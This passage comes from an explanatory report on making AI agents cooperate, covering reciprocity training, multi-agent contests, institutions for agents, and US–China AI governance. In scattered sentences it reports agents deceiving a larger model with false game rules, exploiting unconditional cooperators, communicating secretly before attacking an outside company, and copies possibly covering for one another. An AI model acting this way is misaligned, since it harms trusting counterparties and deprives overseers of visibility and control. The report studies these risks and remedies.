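2. For each round, the training program calculates the agent's own advantage, A, and the other player's advantage, B. It does so by comparing each game with others that had the same random draws.
3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, giving recent ones more weight. Call this sum S.
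4. It gives the agent's action the score A + βγSB. Here β sets how much the other player's result counts, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rounds.
5. It makes actions with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose that cooperating now lowers the agent's result by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and that β and γ are both 1. If earlier rounds went well for the agent, so that S is 2, the score is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training encourages cooperation. If they went badly and S is −2, the score is −1 − 2 × 2 = −5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns something like tit for tat.

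The table shows the average payoff per round in Trust-and-Split for copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

| What training rewarded | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own result | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Advantage Alignment trades some of the joint gain for protection. When Piche and colleagues removed only the extra term βγSB, the agents went back to greedy play in all three games.

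The researchers also trained new agents solely to maximize their own reward against a fixed opponent. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned them a higher reward. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, they learned to cheat. For example, they claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

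The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family, Olmo 3, broke down. The training program needs access to the other player's rewards, which is easy when one developer controls both players but would require rivals to share data. The agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated, which would be a problem in an agent that deals with trusting people. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, they averaged 134 against unconditional cooperators, who got 103.

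An agent that can influence how others learn can use that skill to exploit them or to lead them towards cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a related method for both purposes.

### Cooperating with strangers

Developers have a commercial reason to train their own agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would stop assigning fixed roles to agents and instead train them to divide up work themselves. It cited a research tool from Anthropic in which a team of agents scored 90.2 per cent higher than a lone agent on an internal test, though the team used 3.75 times as many tokens. OpenAI has since trained agents to work together, and believes this led to the secret communication before the attack on Hugging Face. The incentive is weaker for agents from rival companies, whose future dealings with each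 other Epoch AI considered much harder to predict.

Agents that train together may learn one another's habits rather than how to cooperate in general. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small Google model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the software around it, such as the agent's memory.

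The teams practised on published scenarios, and their agents then faced 14 new ones. The scenarios covered five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent. In others, it was a newcomer among strangers.

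The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These scores are weak evidence about current models, because Gemma 2 is small and old. The contest is more useful as a lesson in test design. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the agents had adapted to those scenarios. A developer could pass a familiar safety test in the same way. The contest also counts a strike as cooperation, although it harms the boss. A test that counts only the benefits to a group's members would also rate a cartel highly.

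In an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stefan Torges suggests tournaments between different companies' systems. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment before release. Later developers would then make their systems compatible with the first one. But this would reward whoever released first, so it could make developers hurry.

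### The case for institutions

People do not rely only on one another's good character. Courts, markets and public offices also make it costly to cheat. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that AI progress itself depends on building such institutions for agents:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what the whole system did for the economy.
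2. AI shows the same pattern. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason at length, they produce something like a debate between different points of view, and this accounts for part of their success on hard problems.
3. More powerful AI will therefore come from richer societies of people and agents, so developers should put as much effort into institutions as into agents.

Evans and colleagues compare current training, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, no matter who fills them. Governments could use AI systems in a similar way, to check those used by companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring software for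 discrimination. People would still fill some of the roles.

The argument better supports the claim that institutions matter than the claim that progress depends on them. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as only one of four possible routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. The debates inside a reasoning model also occur within a single system with one task, so they provide little evidence about agents that serve different people. Debate does not always benefit separate agents. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, it removed most of the variety in a team's answers.

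### Who can enforce the rules

A rule helps only if someone can apply it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much common authority exists over the agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared this analysis for the Australian government, which published it in August. It distinguishes three tiers:

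- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations send agents into a shared marketplace or platform and agree on its rules.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them.

The further a system is from singular governance, the fewer of the useful controls any one organisation can apply. The most successful remedies in *Worse Together*, such as a team lead or a shared order of priority, would be easy to introduce in the first tier and perhaps in the second, but nobody could impose them in the third.

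The tiers describe authority over agents, but authority does not guarantee control. OpenAI had authority over every agent in its hacking test, yet the agents attacked an outside company. Reid and colleagues also exclude cases where the people in charge break the agreed rules, so their framework does not cover the main worry hostile states have about each other. It helps readers decide who can act and makes no policy recommendations.

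### Do human institutions fit agents that can be copied?

Reputation works because people cannot easily change their identity. Suppose an agent earns 10 from each honest deal and 30 from a deal in which it cheats, after which nobody trades with that name again. If names are permanent, the agent earns more by staying honest as long as it expects more than three deals. If its owner can register a copy under a new name for 5, each deal in which it cheats brings in 25 after that fee, so cheating always earns more than the 10 from an honest deal.

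A marketplace could require a deposit that agents lose if they cheat. In this example, a deposit of more than 20 makes cheating less profitable than honesty, even if new names are free. The marketplace could also verify which person or company is behind each agent, so that a bad reputation follows the owner. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

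If an AI agent that owns nothing breaks a contract, a court cannot fine it and has to hold its principal liable instead. This works for an established company but not for an anonymous or bankrupt owner, and it rarely works for a government. Votes would also have to belong to principals, because otherwise anyone could gain votes by paying for more copies of an agent.

Copying also undermines the separation of roles. A trial is fair partly because the judge and the attorneys are different people. If copies of one model fill all the roles, they may share blind spots or cover for one another. Evans and colleagues hold that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, but these risks mean that an institution for agents has to identify which model fills each role as well as whom each agent represents.

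A mediator can help even without a court. In the arms race described earlier, suppose each government can hand its decision to a mediator that follows a fixed rule. If both governments accept, the mediator disarms for both, and if only one accepts, it arms for that one. A government that refuses while the other accepts gets at most −2, compared with −1 if it accepts. If the other refuses, accepting loses nothing, because the mediator arms on its behalf. Each government therefore does at least as well by accepting, whatever the other does. This resembles the programs that read each other's code, except that the two sides need to trust only the mediator. They must also be unable to take back their weapons after handing them over, which is the main difficulty between great powers.

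Users could also have a right to appeal to a human arbitrator. This would suit disputes like the one in which Anthropic's agents had incompatible orders, and it would keep agents from bargaining away what their users want. But if agents make a million deals a day and users appeal 1 per cent of them, there would be 10,000 cases a day. At ten minutes per case, with each arbitrator hearing cases for six hours a day, that would take about 280 arbitrators. A platform would probably have to reserve appeals for large or irreversible decisions to keep human review from becoming a bottleneck, as it already has at software companies.

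In some ways, AI agents are easier to govern than people. A platform can test a copy of an agent in thousands of trial disputes before admitting it, keep a complete record of its actions, and require every copy to be corrected after one misbehaves.

### Compatible systems or one joint system

The leading AI developers and their governments would have to reach agreements among themselves, because nobody can exclude them for breaking rules the way a marketplace can exclude its participants.

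Torges suggests that developers could build either separate but compatible systems or one joint system. They could not simply copy a bargaining rule from one neural network to another, because a network holds such rules only implicitly. But they could agree on parts of the training, such as the rewards for bargaining well or the instructions for people who rate the systems' behaviour. They could also agree on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, or all use a bargaining component from the same supplier.

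Two developers choosing a common standard face a problem like the game about the two concerts, in which each player would rather go to the other's favourite than go alone. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice. In a close race, both may commit before seeing the other's choice. Repeated releases let them adjust, but also give each a reason to hold out for the standard it prefers.

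Once two developers share a standard, the agreement needs little outside enforcement, because leaving it would harm them both. Building a joint system would be more work, but Torges thinks that agreement would be much harder to back out of. Competition law might restrict either arrangement.

A standard is self-enforcing only in some games. If a developer could gain by secretly training its system to demand more than the standard allows, the other developers would need a way to check for this.

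### Agreeing to slow down

This problem is worse for agreements on the pace of AI development, because each company may gain by racing while the others hold back. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

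Suppose two companies each gain 3 a month while both keep to an agreed pace and 1 a month while both race. A company that secretly races gains 5 a month until the other finds out, after which both race. Over two years, each company gains 72 if both keep the agreement, and a company that breaks it gains more only if the secret lasts longer than a year. Evaluators who would notice within a few months could therefore make the agreement hold. But if a lead of a few months were enough to secure lasting dominance, discovery would come too late to deter anyone.

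Such evaluators would also have to work in China for the agreement to cover the main competitors. Amodei and Altman published further calls for caution on 30 November, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

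These experts do not speak for the Chinese government, but their openness to working with the United States on safety suggests an agreement is possible. Reporting incidents would not require either country to slow its AI development.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which draws on a White House statement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

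Such a channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

A phone call may not be enough, since a real attacker would also claim the break-in was an accident. Suppose one break-in in ten is deliberate. If every caller blames an accident, a call leaves the chance that a break-in was deliberate at 10 per cent. Now suppose callers must supply technical records, and an innocent government can produce convincing ones 90 per cent of the time and an attacker 10 per cent of the time. Convincing records lower the chance to about 1 per cent, and failure to produce them raises it to 50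 per cent.

The records might also reveal what a country's AI can do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on, and that they would probably need to employ technical staff for this.

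As far as the reports cited here show, the channel was still a plan two months later, at the end of November, with no public definition of an incident. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and other reports on the meeting do not mention the channel opening. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gives 27 November as the date for the next round of talks.

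Bessent said the two leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This understanding goes further than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It also leaves undefined what counts as a major action and how much time a person must have to decide.

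Competition continued in the week of the summit, when the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), while VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

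### What each measure needs from the others

Training requires less trust than rules or agreements because a single developer can start to train agents that reciprocate. Results from Piche and colleagues suggest that such agents lose little to greedy agents and give those agents a reason to cooperate. But reciprocity works only if the parties will meet again. It would not remove a state's reason to attack a rival that is about to become much stronger, and a government can order its agents to attack even if they cooperate well elsewhere.

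Marketplaces can also act without an international agreement, by requiring deposits and verified identities for entry. Their users have to trust the operator, and the operator needs the backing of ordinary courts. On the open internet, the same measures would require common standards.

States need less trust to set up a channel for communicating about incidents than to agree on a slowdown in AI development. Neither government wants an accidental war, so both have reason to use the channel, but under a slowdown each may hope to gain by secretly racing ahead. A slowdown would therefore require inspectors whom both sides trust, and the United States and China have no such arrangement.

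Agreements between states also depend on people monitoring AI agents and keeping records of what they do. A government can report an incident only if its companies have noticed it, and it can show that an intrusion was an accident only if someone has recorded whose agent was involved and what its instructions were.
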